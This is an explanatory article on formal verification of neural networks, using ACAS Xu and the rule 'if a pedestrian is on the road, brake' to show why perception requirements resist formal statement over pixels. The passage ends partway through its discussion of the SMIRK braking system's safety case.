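# Specifying safety properties for vision systems: why "if a pedestrian is on the road, brake" resists formal statement

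## Formal safety properties when the inputs are measurements

Formal verification is the practice of proving, usually with the help of a computer program, that a system behaves as its designers require. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, whereas a proof holds for every input in a stated range. A proof requires a specification, or property, which is a precise statement of which outputs the system may give for which inputs.

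Over the last decade, researchers have made fast progress in verifying neural networks, the trained functions now widely used in image recognition and automated driving. Specifying the properties to verify remains difficult. "If a pedestrian is on the road, brake" is a rule that any driver understands, and it already has the if-then form of a specification. It is easy to make precise for a system that receives a distance and a speed, but very hard for one that receives a camera image. The easy case comes first because, without it, the difficulty of the other is hard to see.

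### The form of a specification

A trained neural network is a fixed function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns another list, f(x). It computes f(x) through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. This function is usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Every step is ordinary arithmetic, so a question about what f can output is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

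Most properties of such a function fit one template:

for all x, if pre(x) then post(f(x)).

The precondition, pre, selects the inputs the property covers, and the postcondition, post, constrains the outputs for those inputs. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, surveys the kinds of property people have tried to state for networks and takes this template directly from the verification of ordinary programs. In its version, the postcondition can also refer to the input, so the permitted output can vary with it.

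*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same idea geometrically by defining a property as a pair of sets, one of inputs and one of outputs. A network satisfies the property when it maps every point in the input set to a point in the output set. The input sets are boxes, which give each input number a lower and an upper limit. The output sets combine comparisons, such as "output 1 is at most 1500" or "output 1 is not the largest". Local robustness, which requires a network's answer to stay the same for every input within a fixed distance of a given input, is a special case in which the box surrounds that input.

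Because the template begins with "if", a property requires nothing for inputs outside its precondition. A handful of properties is therefore nearly always a partial description of good behaviour. Seshia and colleagues make the same observation about the pre- and postconditions in the neural network literature.

### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. It usually starts by restating the problem as a search for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies pre but violates post. If no counterexample exists, the property holds.

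A safety property can be checked by searching for a counterexample with a method guaranteed to find one if it exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) does this by writing the whole network as a system of linear equations and inequalities, plus one extra condition for each ReLU. Linear systems are routine to solve, but the ReLUs make the problem hard. Each ReLU either passes its value through or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations of states. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm can still be practical because it lets the ReLU conditions fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and guesses a ReLU's state only when repairs keep failing. They often found that fixing the states of about 10% of the ReLUs determined the rest.

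The other way is to compute limits on the outputs for the entire input set at once. For example, a toy network has one input x, two hidden nodes with values max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds the two. The property to check is that the output is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Each hidden node lies between 0 and 1 over that range, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both nodes being above zero at once, which never happens. Splitting the range at x = 0 and repeating the calculation fixes this. The second node is always 0 on the right half and the first is always 0 on the left half, so the output is at most 1 on both halves and the property holds.

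If the property had required an output of at most 0.9, no amount of splitting would have proved it, and a search would soon have found the counterexample x = 0.95.

Real verifiers use a similar method with tighter bounds. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes a verifier that carries linear formulas in the inputs through the network instead of plain numbers, which preserves some of the dependence between nodes that the toy calculation lost. Where the bounds are still too loose, the verifier picks the ReLU that contributes most to the looseness and analyzes its two states separately. On average, it ran 5,000 times faster than Reluplex. The leading tools in 2026 still combine bounds with splitting, now on graphics processors, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen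 and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest for verifiers on a shared set of problems.

A verifier can return three answers. "Proved" means that no input in the precondition breaks the postcondition. "Counterexample" comes with an input that breaks it, which anyone can check by running the network. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its bounds were too loose to decide. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this last case the "unknown dilemma". The computed output region extends beyond the permitted one, and the user cannot tell whether the network violates the property or the approximation is too loose. An "unknown" is therefore not evidence that the network is safe or unsafe.

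Proofs also deserve some caution, partly because most verifiers compute with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues stated that their safeguards against rounding error were not a guarantee. At the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample on the main set of problems, although the winning tool did so only once. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of producing proofs that a separate program can check.

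### ACAS Xu: five inputs with names

The standard example of a network with a written specification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Based on the states of its own aircraft and a nearby one, the intruder, it recommends one of five actions: clear of conflict (carry on), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The original design stored its recommendations in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers trained neural networks to replace the table. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

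There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous recommendations and nine values of the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs and outputs a score for every action. The recommendation is the action with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks, with thresholds. The table sets out the preconditions of two of them.

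| Input | Unit | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | feet | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | radians | any | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | radians | any | at least 3.10 |
| Own speed | feet per second | at least 1,145 | at least 980 |
| Intruder's speed | feet per second | at most 60 | at least 960 |

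Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500 when an intruder is far away (about 17 kilometres) and much slower than one's own aircraft. Low scores are good, so this prevents the network from scoring that advice very badly when nothing is near. Property 3 applies when the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and flying almost exactly the opposite way, at speeds that close the gap in under a second. In that case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

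An expert in air traffic could write these properties down without knowing anything about neural networks. Every input is a physical quantity with a unit, so "directly ahead" or "coming towards us" translates into limits on one or two inputs. The outputs have names as well. The expert then has to choose the numbers, and people can argue about whether 1,800 feet is the right limit because they agree on what the 1,800 refers to. Choosing which networks a property covers also takes knowledge of air traffic. Property 3 applies to 42 of the 45 networks. It leaves out the three for which the previous recommendation was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not be at the same height for at least a minute, presumably because carrying on is reasonable in that situation.

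Even so, one of the experts' properties was stricter than necessary. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks the property was meant for. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous recommendation, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. A counterexample to property 8, however, revealed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. In both cases, a person could look at the five input values, picture the two aircraft, and decide whether the network or the property was wrong.

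Proving these properties was once slow, but verification is now close to a solved problem for networks of this size with inputs of this kind. In 2017 Reluplex took about four and a half days of computing to prove property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. The 2026 competition used the same ten properties, which make 186 problems across the 45 networks, and allowed 116 seconds per problem. Three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, settled 92 and left the rest undecided.

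However, the proofs cover only the networks. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft that follows the networks' recommendations avoids the collision.

### The braking rule for a controller that receives a distance

The pedestrian rule can be stated formally in the same way if the controller receives the right numbers. Suppose a small network controls a car's brakes and has two inputs: d, the distance in metres to the nearest pedestrian ahead, and v, the car's speed in metres per second. It outputs one score for "brake" and one for "continue", and the car takes the action with the higher score.

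Physics supplies the threshold. A car at speed v that takes a time t to react and then slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. Take a city speed of 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The car covers 6.9 m before the brakes bite and another 13.8 m while slowing down, 20.7 m in all. Adding a margin of 4.3 m gives a round 25 m, and the property becomes:

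for all d and v, if 0 ≤ d ≤ 25 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 13.9, then the score for "brake" is higher than the score for "continue".

This input region is a two-dimensional box, simpler than any in ACAS Xu, and a verifier should have little trouble checking a small network over it. A proof would show that the network never chooses "continue" for any combination of distance and speed in the box.

The rule is crude. A car moving at 5 m/s needs only about 4.3 m to stop, yet the box requires it to brake for somebody 25 m away. A tighter precondition would let the distance depend on the speed, as in d ≤ 0.5v + v²/14 + 4.3. That region has a curved edge, but a set of narrower boxes can cover it as closely as one likes. The box also leaves out speeds above 13.9 m/s, where the need to brake is greater. A network that always brakes satisfies the property, so the engineer needs a second one that requires "continue"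 when the road is clear for, say, 60 m. ACAS Xu has similar properties. Property 6, for example, requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away and well off to the side or behind. The engineer can make all of these repairs by choosing better numbers for quantities that are already there.

Other gaps lie outside the network. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m in front of a car at 50 km/h, the controller outputs "brake", as the property requires, and the car still hits them. The assumed deceleration of 7 m/s² is also wrong for a wet road. Avoiding a collision is a requirement on the whole car and its surroundings. Seshia and colleagues give an example for automatic emergency braking, written in a notation for conditions that must hold over time: whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to other objects exceeds a fixed minimum. This requirement is also precise, and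 it also refers to a distance.

### Where the distance comes from

The property contains no term for "pedestrian". The word appears only in the description of d, "the distance to the nearest pedestrian ahead". Before d reaches the controller, some other part of the car, or a person, has identified the pedestrian and measured the distance. If the "pedestrian" is really a lamp post, or a child was missed, the proof about the controller remains valid but the car is still dangerous. ACAS Xu also depends on earlier detection, since its first input is the distance to an intruder that the sensors have already found.

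Measurements like these are structured inputs, in which every number has a stated meaning. An image or a sound recording is unstructured, because its meaning lies in the pattern of many numbers. In modern cars, a neural network often also does the earlier step of identifying what is in the image. Seshia and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for such a network when its task imitates human perception.

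The number of inputs is only part of the reason. A 1920 by 1080 camera image has about two million pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, which makes some six million inputs where the braking controller had two. Verifiers already accept large inputs, and one image network in the 2026 competition takes 150,528 numbers. The template also lets an engineer write a lower and an upper limit for each input. But each limit would apply to a quantity like the amount of red in row 600, column 900. That value might come from a coat, a brake light or a shop sign, and it can stay the same when the person in the picture walks away. None of the six million inputs represents "distance", to which the 25 m could apply, or "person".

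## Why the pedestrian rule cannot be written over pixels

A network that receives camera images needs the same braking rule as the controller that received a distance. In the if-then template, the rule would read:

for all images x, if Pedestrian(x) and OnRoad(x), then f(x) = brake.

Pedestrian and OnRoad are predicates, conditions that are either true or false of any given image. A verifier cannot check the rule until someone defines both as arithmetic on pixel values. "Brake" and "for all images" also need precise definitions, and "brake" is the easiest to define.

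### "Brake"

The outputs of a braking network have names, so an engineer can write conditions on them directly, but the rule doesn't specify when to brake or how hard. The car from the earlier calculation, which drives at 13.9 m/s and reacts after 0.5 s, needs a steady deceleration of about 1.3 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 80 m away, which is gentle. At 25 m it needs about 5.3 m/s², which is hard braking. A postcondition that required hard braking for every visible pedestrian would stop the car for people far down the street. One that accepted any braking would pass a network that barely slows the car at 25 m. The right output depends on the pedestrian's distance, which is not one of the network's inputs.

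The reverse requirement, that the car must not brake without a reason, also needs a more precise definition. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, is an early discussion of how the car industry's functional safety standard applies to cameras and radar. It starts from the goal that "unintended" emergency braking must not happen, which nobody can check until "unintended" is defined. The paper refines the goal to "the brake must not activate if no obstacle is detected", and points out that this is already an assumption, since some needless braking endangers nobody.

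### "On the road"

Whether somebody is on the road depends on positions in three dimensions, and a camera image has only two. An object H metres tall and Z metres away appears F·H/Z pixels tall, where F is a constant of the camera. With F = 1000, a 1.8 m adult at 40 m and a 0.9 m child at 20 m both appear 45 pixels tall. The car needs 20.7 m to stop, so it can stop before reaching the adult but not the child.

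More assumptions can resolve the ambiguity. If the road is flat and the camera sits 1.4 m above it, the adult's feet appear 35 pixels below the horizon and the child's feet 70 pixels below it. But a parked car may hide the feet, and the road may slope. A person 30 m away who steps 30 cm sideways from the kerb onto the road shifts by 10 pixels in the image. A formula for OnRoad would have to locate the feet and the edge of the road to that precision, but "feet" and "road", like "pedestrian", are not conditions on single pixels.

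A video contains more information than a single image, because nearby things shift faster than distant ones as the car moves, but it also multiplies the number of inputs. Even with video, a camera records so little of a moving scene that a complete representation is unlikely and perhaps impossible in theory, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aerospace, rail and car industries.

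### "If", for all images

To write the rule over pixels, someone has to state which images it covers. With some six million values per image, each from 0 to 255, the number of possible images has about 15 million digits. Nearly all of them look like television static. In *CAMUS* (2019), Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues point out that, for perception systems in general, every such array is technically an image, but few make sense, and nobody can describe which ones.

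*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) examines an Audi network that turns camera images into the next point for the car to steer towards. It reports that verification with x ranging over all pixel arrays always produces counterexamples far from anything a camera would record, such as images without texture, and that experts reject them. A person could judge the ACAS Xu counterexamples by picturing the two aircraft, but an image of static doesn't depict a scene to judge.

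With a good enough predicate for "pedestrian", the braking rule does not need a separate set of valid images. Static contains no pedestrian, so a rule that begins "if Pedestrian(x)" does not apply to it. The companion rule still needs that set, because it requires "continue" whenever the road is clear of pedestrians, and so it applies to static. Without the set, a network that brakes at an image of noise would fail the rule, although this would not matter to drivers.

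To exclude the noise, somebody has to define a realistic image. Girard-Satabin and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this in general, because characterising the plausible images would already amount to solving the perception problem. Car makers face a similar difficulty when they define a system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, light and weather in which it is meant to work. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, argue that nobody can define this domain completely. Anything physically possible can happen, including a cyclist on a motorway, so every division into relevant and irrelevant conditions leaves something out. Engineers still have to choose a division, since they need a finite description to build and test against.

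Girard-Satabin and colleagues condense the situation into one formula:

∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

Here ∀ means "for all", and Φ is the property that the output should have. The question mark after ∈ takes the place of the set of meaningful images. Φ has a question mark because the correct output for x depends on whether x shows pedestrians and where they are, and the pixel values do not come with that information. *CAMUS* addresses this by quantifying over the settings of a simulator that draws the images, instead of over the images themselves.

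### "A pedestrian": the argument that a definition would be a detector

The ACAS Xu experts defined "directly ahead" by putting limits on the inputs, but one set of limits on pixel values cannot define "pedestrian". Suppose a camera photographs a woman in a dark coat 30 m away. Letting each pixel vary by a few units around its recorded value gives a box of images, all of which show her. She covers about 1,000 pixels, and if she takes one step to the left, about 2,000 pixels change, which puts the new image outside the box. Images of her in a white coat, under a street lamp or behind an umbrella are also outside it. Defining "pedestrian" over pixels would require a box for every combination of person, clothing, posture, position and light, or else a formula for what all these images have in common.

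There is a well-known argument that no such formula is to be had. It runs as follows:

1. A formal condition for "pedestrian" over pixels would settle, for every image, whether it shows a pedestrian.
2. A programmer could turn this condition into a pedestrian detector.
3. Engineers train networks to detect pedestrians because nobody has managed to write such a program by hand.
4. So nobody has the condition, and the specification is missing for exactly the networks that need one.

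In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) use the example of a car that must slow down for stop signs. A formal version of this rule would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign at the level of pixels. They argue that if this were possible, machine learning would be unnecessary, because one could implement a detector from the specification. Girard-Satabin and colleagues similarly claim that a method that extracted the number and location of pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already have solved the problem of the safe self-driving car.

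For the word "impossible", Xie and colleagues cite *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry ask what the specification could be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They call specifications for such components "hard, even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", the test in which a machine has to pass for a human. This is a slightly different reason. When the standard of correctness is whatever a person would judge, writing the specification means writing down human judgement. A later revision drops the reference to Turing and says that correctness in the classic sense needs a formal definition of each type of road user, which it calls "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

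*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) applies this argument to engineering practice by adapting the car industry's safety standard. Before using machine learning, a team must check whether it can completely specify the requirement. If it can, it must program the component in the ordinary way. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" cannot be completely specified, so machine learning is allowed.

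The engineers have labelled examples instead of a specification. Salay and Czarnecki reject these as a substitute, because a training set covers only its members, while a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. Spanfelner and colleagues note that even a database of thousands of hours of driving contains a very small share of all possible driving situations.

### How much the argument proves

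The argument that the rule cannot be written over pixels is weakest where it moves from a condition to a program. A specification need not be something that a computer can run, let alone run quickly. Perfect play in chess can be defined exactly in a few lines, but nobody has a program that plays perfectly. We can define "pedestrian" indirectly too, by saying that an image x shows a pedestrian if there exists a scene with a person in it from which a camera would have produced x. This definition does not give us a detector, because a program would have to search through all possible scenes.

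The indirect definition is only of limited help. It requires us to define scenes, persons and cameras, which are not obviously easier to define than pixel patterns. Current verifiers also cannot use it as it stands. According to Xie and colleagues, they accept only simple constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, typically without any "there exists". In practice, then, a condition that a verifier can use is close to one that a programmer can run, so the argument largely holds.

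The claim that the rule cannot be written over pixels also applies only to complete definitions of a pedestrian. Engineers may well be able to write a condition that picks out some pedestrians, or that excludes some things that are not pedestrians, and Salay and Czarnecki ask them for the strongest partial specification they can find.

Engineers have built good pedestrian detectors by training them, so the claim that nobody can write a detector needs the most revision. Delseny and colleagues remark that learned detectors perform well, at least in some conditions, while an unambiguous definition of "pedestrian" remains an open issue. But a trained detector g is a formula over pixels. The condition "Pedestrian(x) holds if g(x) > 0" is precise, is defined for every image, and uses only arithmetic that verifiers already handle, so the conclusion that nobody has a formal pixel condition is, taken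 literally, false.

Nobody has a condition over pixels that a person can read and compare with what they mean by "pedestrian." Salay and Czarnecki say a specification should describe a large set of cases, have an exact meaning, allow automated queries, and let a human grasp the limits of the set by examining the specification. A trained network meets the first two criteria, and verifiers can answer some queries about it, but it fails the last. The later revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* mentions image networks with up to 60 million parameters, and nobody can object to one of those parameters as an expert might object to the 1,800 feet in an ACAS Xu property.

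If the pedestrian detector g and the braking network both miss people in wheelchairs, a proof that the braking network agrees with g will succeed, but the car will still hit them. Xie and colleagues accept a controlled form of this risk by using trained networks inside specifications.

### Legs, arms, torso, head

A natural way to get a readable definition is to build it from parts. Salay and Czarnecki try this with a sufficient condition, which is one that guarantees a pedestrian whenever it holds. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing, is very likely a pedestrian. In logical notation, their formula states that the image I contains

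two different legs l and l′, two different arms a and a′, a torso t and a head h, such that Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′).

The printed formula does not connect the head to the body, and it omits the standing posture. A reader can find both errors in a minute, which would not be possible in a network with millions of weights.

However, no program can apply the formula to an image. To check whether an array of pixels satisfies it, the program needs definitions of "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", and these terms are as hard to define over pixels as "pedestrian" was. A leg could be defined as a thigh, a shin and a foot, but each further definition introduces more terms with the same problem. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a question in cognitive science about how symbols come to refer to anything other than more symbols.

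The ACAS Xu properties avoid this regress of definitions because their terms refer to quantities that sensors measure. "Distance to the intruder" is a number in feet, and nobody needs to define it further to check the property. For images, the definitions can end in a formula over pixels, which is the formula we lack, or in a component that has learned from examples.

As a compromise, Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing the body as a wire frame with joints, which fits people's intuition about bodies and which a program can match against an image. Their example is the Deformable Part Model, an older method that represents an object as parts in a flexible arrangement and worked well for detecting pedestrians. Engineers still have to train it partly from examples, so part of its meaning depends on the data. But a person can look at the frame and see what it covers, which makes it a better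 candidate for a specification than an ordinary neural network.

### A clear concept and a concept with unclear edges

"Pedestrian" has no readable pixel formula, and it is also unclear at the edges. These two problems are easy to confuse. A stop sign has only the first, which is why it serves Xie and colleagues so well as an example. Traffic regulations fix its shape, colour and wording, and people hardly ever disagree about whether something is one, but there is still no readable pixel formula for it. Even if a committee settled every borderline case of "pedestrian", it would not have a pixel formula. Nor would a perfect record of every object in the scene settle whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian.

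The white paper by Delseny and colleagues uses dictionary definitions to show how unclear the edges of "pedestrian" are. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs, for whom the car must also brake. The engineer therefore replaces "pedestrian" with "person", but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", and the engineer keeps replacing one word with another without end. The white paper adds that the wheelchair case may show that the original requirement was wrong rather than ambiguous, and that every definition outside mathematics has this problem of endless substitution. The problem causes more trouble in perception because of what the white paper calls the semantic gap, the distance between a concept such as "human" and the data that the system receives.

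The table sorts some hard cases by what makes them hard.

| Case | Why it is hard | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | The word: the person is not on foot | A decision about the rule |
| Person pushing a bicycle | The word: pedestrian or cyclist | A decision about the rule |
| Mannequin in a shop window | The pixels: it has legs, arms, torso and head | Context, such as the window around it |
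| Life-size poster of a person | The pixels: they can match those of a real person | A measurement of depth |
| Reflection in a glass front | The position: the person is real but stands elsewhere | Locating the glass and the person |
| Person about to step off the kerb | The future: the image is the same if they wait | A prediction, and a decision about how much risk to accept |

Deciding who counts as a pedestrian is easy when the car should do the same thing either way. The braking rule can include wheelchair users and people with bicycles. But such a list has no natural end. Marko and colleagues ask when a list that runs "cars, bike, pedestrians, wheelchairs, and so on" is sufficiently complete, and they note that new cases appear over time, as when e-scooters entered traffic or pedestrians began to wear face masks. The label also matters because other parts of the car use it to predict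 how an object will move. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) recounts that before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, sensors had detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, but the software did not classify her consistently.

A good enough poster of a pedestrian, seen from the right spot, produces the same pixel values as a real person. A network computes one output for each array of pixels, so it cannot brake for the person and drive past the poster if their arrays are identical. No condition on the pixels can be correct in both cases. A car with another sensor, such as lidar, could distinguish them. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and would register the poster as a flat surface.

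Even the complete present state of a scene is not enough to tell whether a person at the kerb will step onto the road. Two people can stand in the same place in the same posture, and only one of them steps out a second later. Yet rules for drivers refer to people who are about to cross. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) works through an excerpt from the German road traffic regulation using two scenes, one with a pedestrian attempting to use a marked crossing and one with a pedestrian crossing the road between the car and the crossing. "Attempting" describes an intention, which a vision system has to infer from posture and movement. Spanfelner and colleagues expect that such interpretation and prediction will never be complete enough to rule out errors, whatever sensors and computers become available.

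The rule must also specify how visible a pedestrian has to be. At 200 m, with the camera from before, an adult is 9 pixels tall, and a rule that covers every pedestrian in the image would cover this one. According to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, the most basic question is whether a classifier must be right about every object within lidar range or every object at least some number of pixels across. The two requirements differ on whether it must be right about a nearby child when only a hand is visible behind a van. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, split the requirement in two. One part describes the concept, including posture, activity, clothing, lighting and how much of the person is hidden. The other sets how far away, how quickly and how reliably the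 system must detect a pedestrian. The split makes the choices explicit, but the words in the first part still need grounding.

### The same analysis for a siren

The same problem arises with sound. A driver can follow "when a siren approaches, pull over" as easily as the pedestrian rule, but the siren rule is just as hard to define over audio samples. Three seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second are 48,000 measurements of air pressure, none of which identifies a siren on its own. Most lists of 48,000 numbers are noise, so the set of valid recordings is as hard to describe as the set of valid images. *CAMUS* includes speech recognition among the tasks whose input has no formal definition.

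"Siren" may be easier to define formally than "pedestrian". Suppose the local sirens alternate between 450 and 600 Hz. The Fourier transform, a standard calculation, extracts the strength of each pitch from the audio samples, so an engineer could write a readable condition requiring the sound to be alternately strong at 450 Hz and 600 Hz in a fixed rhythm. This condition is much closer to a usable definition than any formula for a leg. It still misses a siren when traffic noise covers one of the tones, and it accepts a siren in a radio play.

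"Approaches" causes the same trouble as "on the road", because it describes positions, which the recording only partly determines. If an ambulance drives towards a stationary car at 25 m/s, its two pitches rise to about 485 and 647 Hz, but a stationary siren with slightly higher tones would sound the same. Growing loudness suggests an approach, but a siren also gets louder when the ambulance comes out from behind a building or when somebody opens a car window. A car driving towards an ambulance parked at the roadside with its siren on records almost the same sound as a waiting car that an ambulance is about to reach, although only the second car has to make way. "Pull over" is also less definite than "brake", because the manoeuvre depends on where there is room.

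## Requirements that avoid defining a pedestrian

Carmakers sell cars that brake for pedestrians, and regulators test those cars. Both need requirements that someone can check, but nobody has a readable definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. They usually replace the word with something easier to determine, such as the presence of any obstacle or the position of a test mannequin, and each replacement changes what the braking rule covers.

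### Any obstacle in the path

A car that brakes for every obstacle in its path also brakes for every pedestrian in its path, because every pedestrian is an obstacle. In logical terms, if Pedestrian(s) implies Obstacle(s) in every situation s, then the rule

for all s, if Obstacle(s) then brake

guarantees the same rule with Pedestrian(s) in place of Obstacle(s). The engineer has strengthened the requirement and no longer has to define what separates a person from a litter bin.

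Other sensors can detect an obstacle without classifying it. Salay and Czarnecki argue that engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and program it by hand with lidar or radar. Lidar, for instance, records the position of each reflection as x metres ahead, y metres to the side and z metres above the road. An engineer could define an obstacle as at least five reflections with 0 < x < 25, −1.2 < y < 1.2 and z > 0.3.

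Anyone can read this definition and object to it. Someone lying on the road after a fall may rise less than 30 cm above it, so the definition misses them and "every pedestrian is an obstacle" is false. Lowering the limit to 10 cm would include them, but the car would then brake for slight hills, because a road that starts to climb by 1% rises 25 cm over the next 25 m.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest running a programmed obstacle detector alongside the trained pedestrian detector. Only the programmed detector is responsible for safety, and the trained one improves the driving within the limits the programmed detector sets. They say the aim is to guarantee safety with a "zero error rate", but that can be true at best of the program's logic, since the sensors may still return too few points from a real obstacle.

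A rule to brake for any obstacle would cause needless braking, for a drifting plastic bag, a low branch or a cloud of steam. Existing systems already make similar errors. The trucking magazine Land Line, in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, reports that truck drivers have described automatic braking for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a curve. US regulators are also investigating 18 complaints about trucks braking with no obstacle on the road, in some cases to a complete stop in a travel lane. These trucks may not have used a simple obstacle rule, so the complaints don't measure how much needless braking such a rule would cause, but they do show that false braking can be dangerous.

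The obstacle rule is usually enough for an object already in the path. Salay and Czarnecki give the exception of a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and so has to know which of them is a person.

A more common difficulty is the person who has not yet stepped onto the road. The car from the earlier calculations takes about 2.5 s to stop from 50 km/h, and somebody walking at 5 km/h covers 3.5 m in that time. To be sure of stopping for anyone who might step out, the car would have to treat every object within 3.5 m of its path as a possible pedestrian. On an ordinary street, that includes parked cars and lamp posts, so the car could hardly drive at all. To avoid this, the requirement has to distinguish objects that can walk from those that can't, which again means defining a pedestrian.

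### Conditions that settle some of the cases

Even an incomplete specification of "pedestrian" is useful, because much of the car industry's safety process depends on having a specification. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, recommends dozens of methods for verifying and testing software. Salay and Czarnecki assessed which of these engineers can still apply to a trained component, giving more weight to the methods the standard recommends most strongly. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable, even if people can interpret the component's inner workings. With a specification but a component that people cannot interpret, as is usual for a neural network, 97% of the testing methods and 26% of the verification methods remain usable. The last two figures assume a complete specification, so fewer methods would be usable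 with a partial one.

For a classifier F that answers "yes" or "no" to the question whether an image I shows a pedestrian, Salay and Czarnecki build the partial specification from two conditions:

- sufficient: if I satisfies C_suf, then F(I) = yes
- necessary: if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies C_nec

Their sufficient condition is a body with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. Their necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet (2.44 m). Anything taller is very likely not a pedestrian, but a shorter object may be a person, a dog or a bush. The network must answer "yes" for an object that meets the sufficient condition and "no" for one that fails the necessary condition. For any other object, the specification permits either answer, and the network relies on its training.

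The two conditions protect against different errors. A network that answers "no" to every image meets any necessary condition but misses every pedestrian, so proving that a network respects the 8-foot limit does not show that it detects people. A network that always answers "yes" meets any sufficient condition but makes the car brake constantly.

In Salay and Czarnecki's design, an ordinary program checks the sufficient condition first, answers "yes" wherever it holds, and passes the images it cannot settle to the trained network. To check the body-parts condition, the program would first have to find legs and arms, which brings back the grounding regress.

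The necessary condition serves as a fallback definition when the trained detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence. The car then treats the object as a pedestrian if it is less than 8 feet tall. Every real pedestrian meets a true necessary condition, so this fallback errs towards braking. The obstacle rule works the same way, with an even weaker necessary condition.

However, the fallback applies only when the detector has found something and is unsure about it. If the detector confidently misses a person, the height check never runs. Salay and Czarnecki themselves note that a common measure of confidence becomes less reliable for rare inputs, the ones for which the car needs it most.

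The car also needs to know the distance to a person to convert their height in pixels to metres. In the example camera, a 1.8 m adult 20 m away appears 90 pixels tall. If the car wrongly estimates the distance as 28 m, it computes a height of 2.52 m, and the adult no longer counts as a pedestrian. The height condition is much easier to check than "pedestrian", but the result depends on the distance measurement.

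Salay and Czarnecki list other kinds of partial knowledge that engineers can write down. A rule about context could exclude figures in a shop window, since they may be mannequins. A statistical rule could give the distribution of pedestrian heights. Engineers cannot use such a rule to check a single image, but they can use it to detect that a training set contains far too few children.

### A threshold around an undefined word

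Engineers can also keep the word "pedestrian" and make the rest of the requirement precise. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) does this for SMIRK, an automatic braking system that runs in a simulator. The paper presents SMIRK's complete safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended conditions. SMIRK uses radar to track objects and a neural network to recognise pedestrians in the camera image.

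The main system requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. SMIRK must not miss such a pedestrian or brake for anything else. A rule to brake for any obstacle would therefore violate the requirement, because the car would also stop for a litter bin.

The network must therefore recognise a pedestrian when the radar measures less than 4 seconds to collision, and it must reject false detections on inputs that do not resemble its training data.

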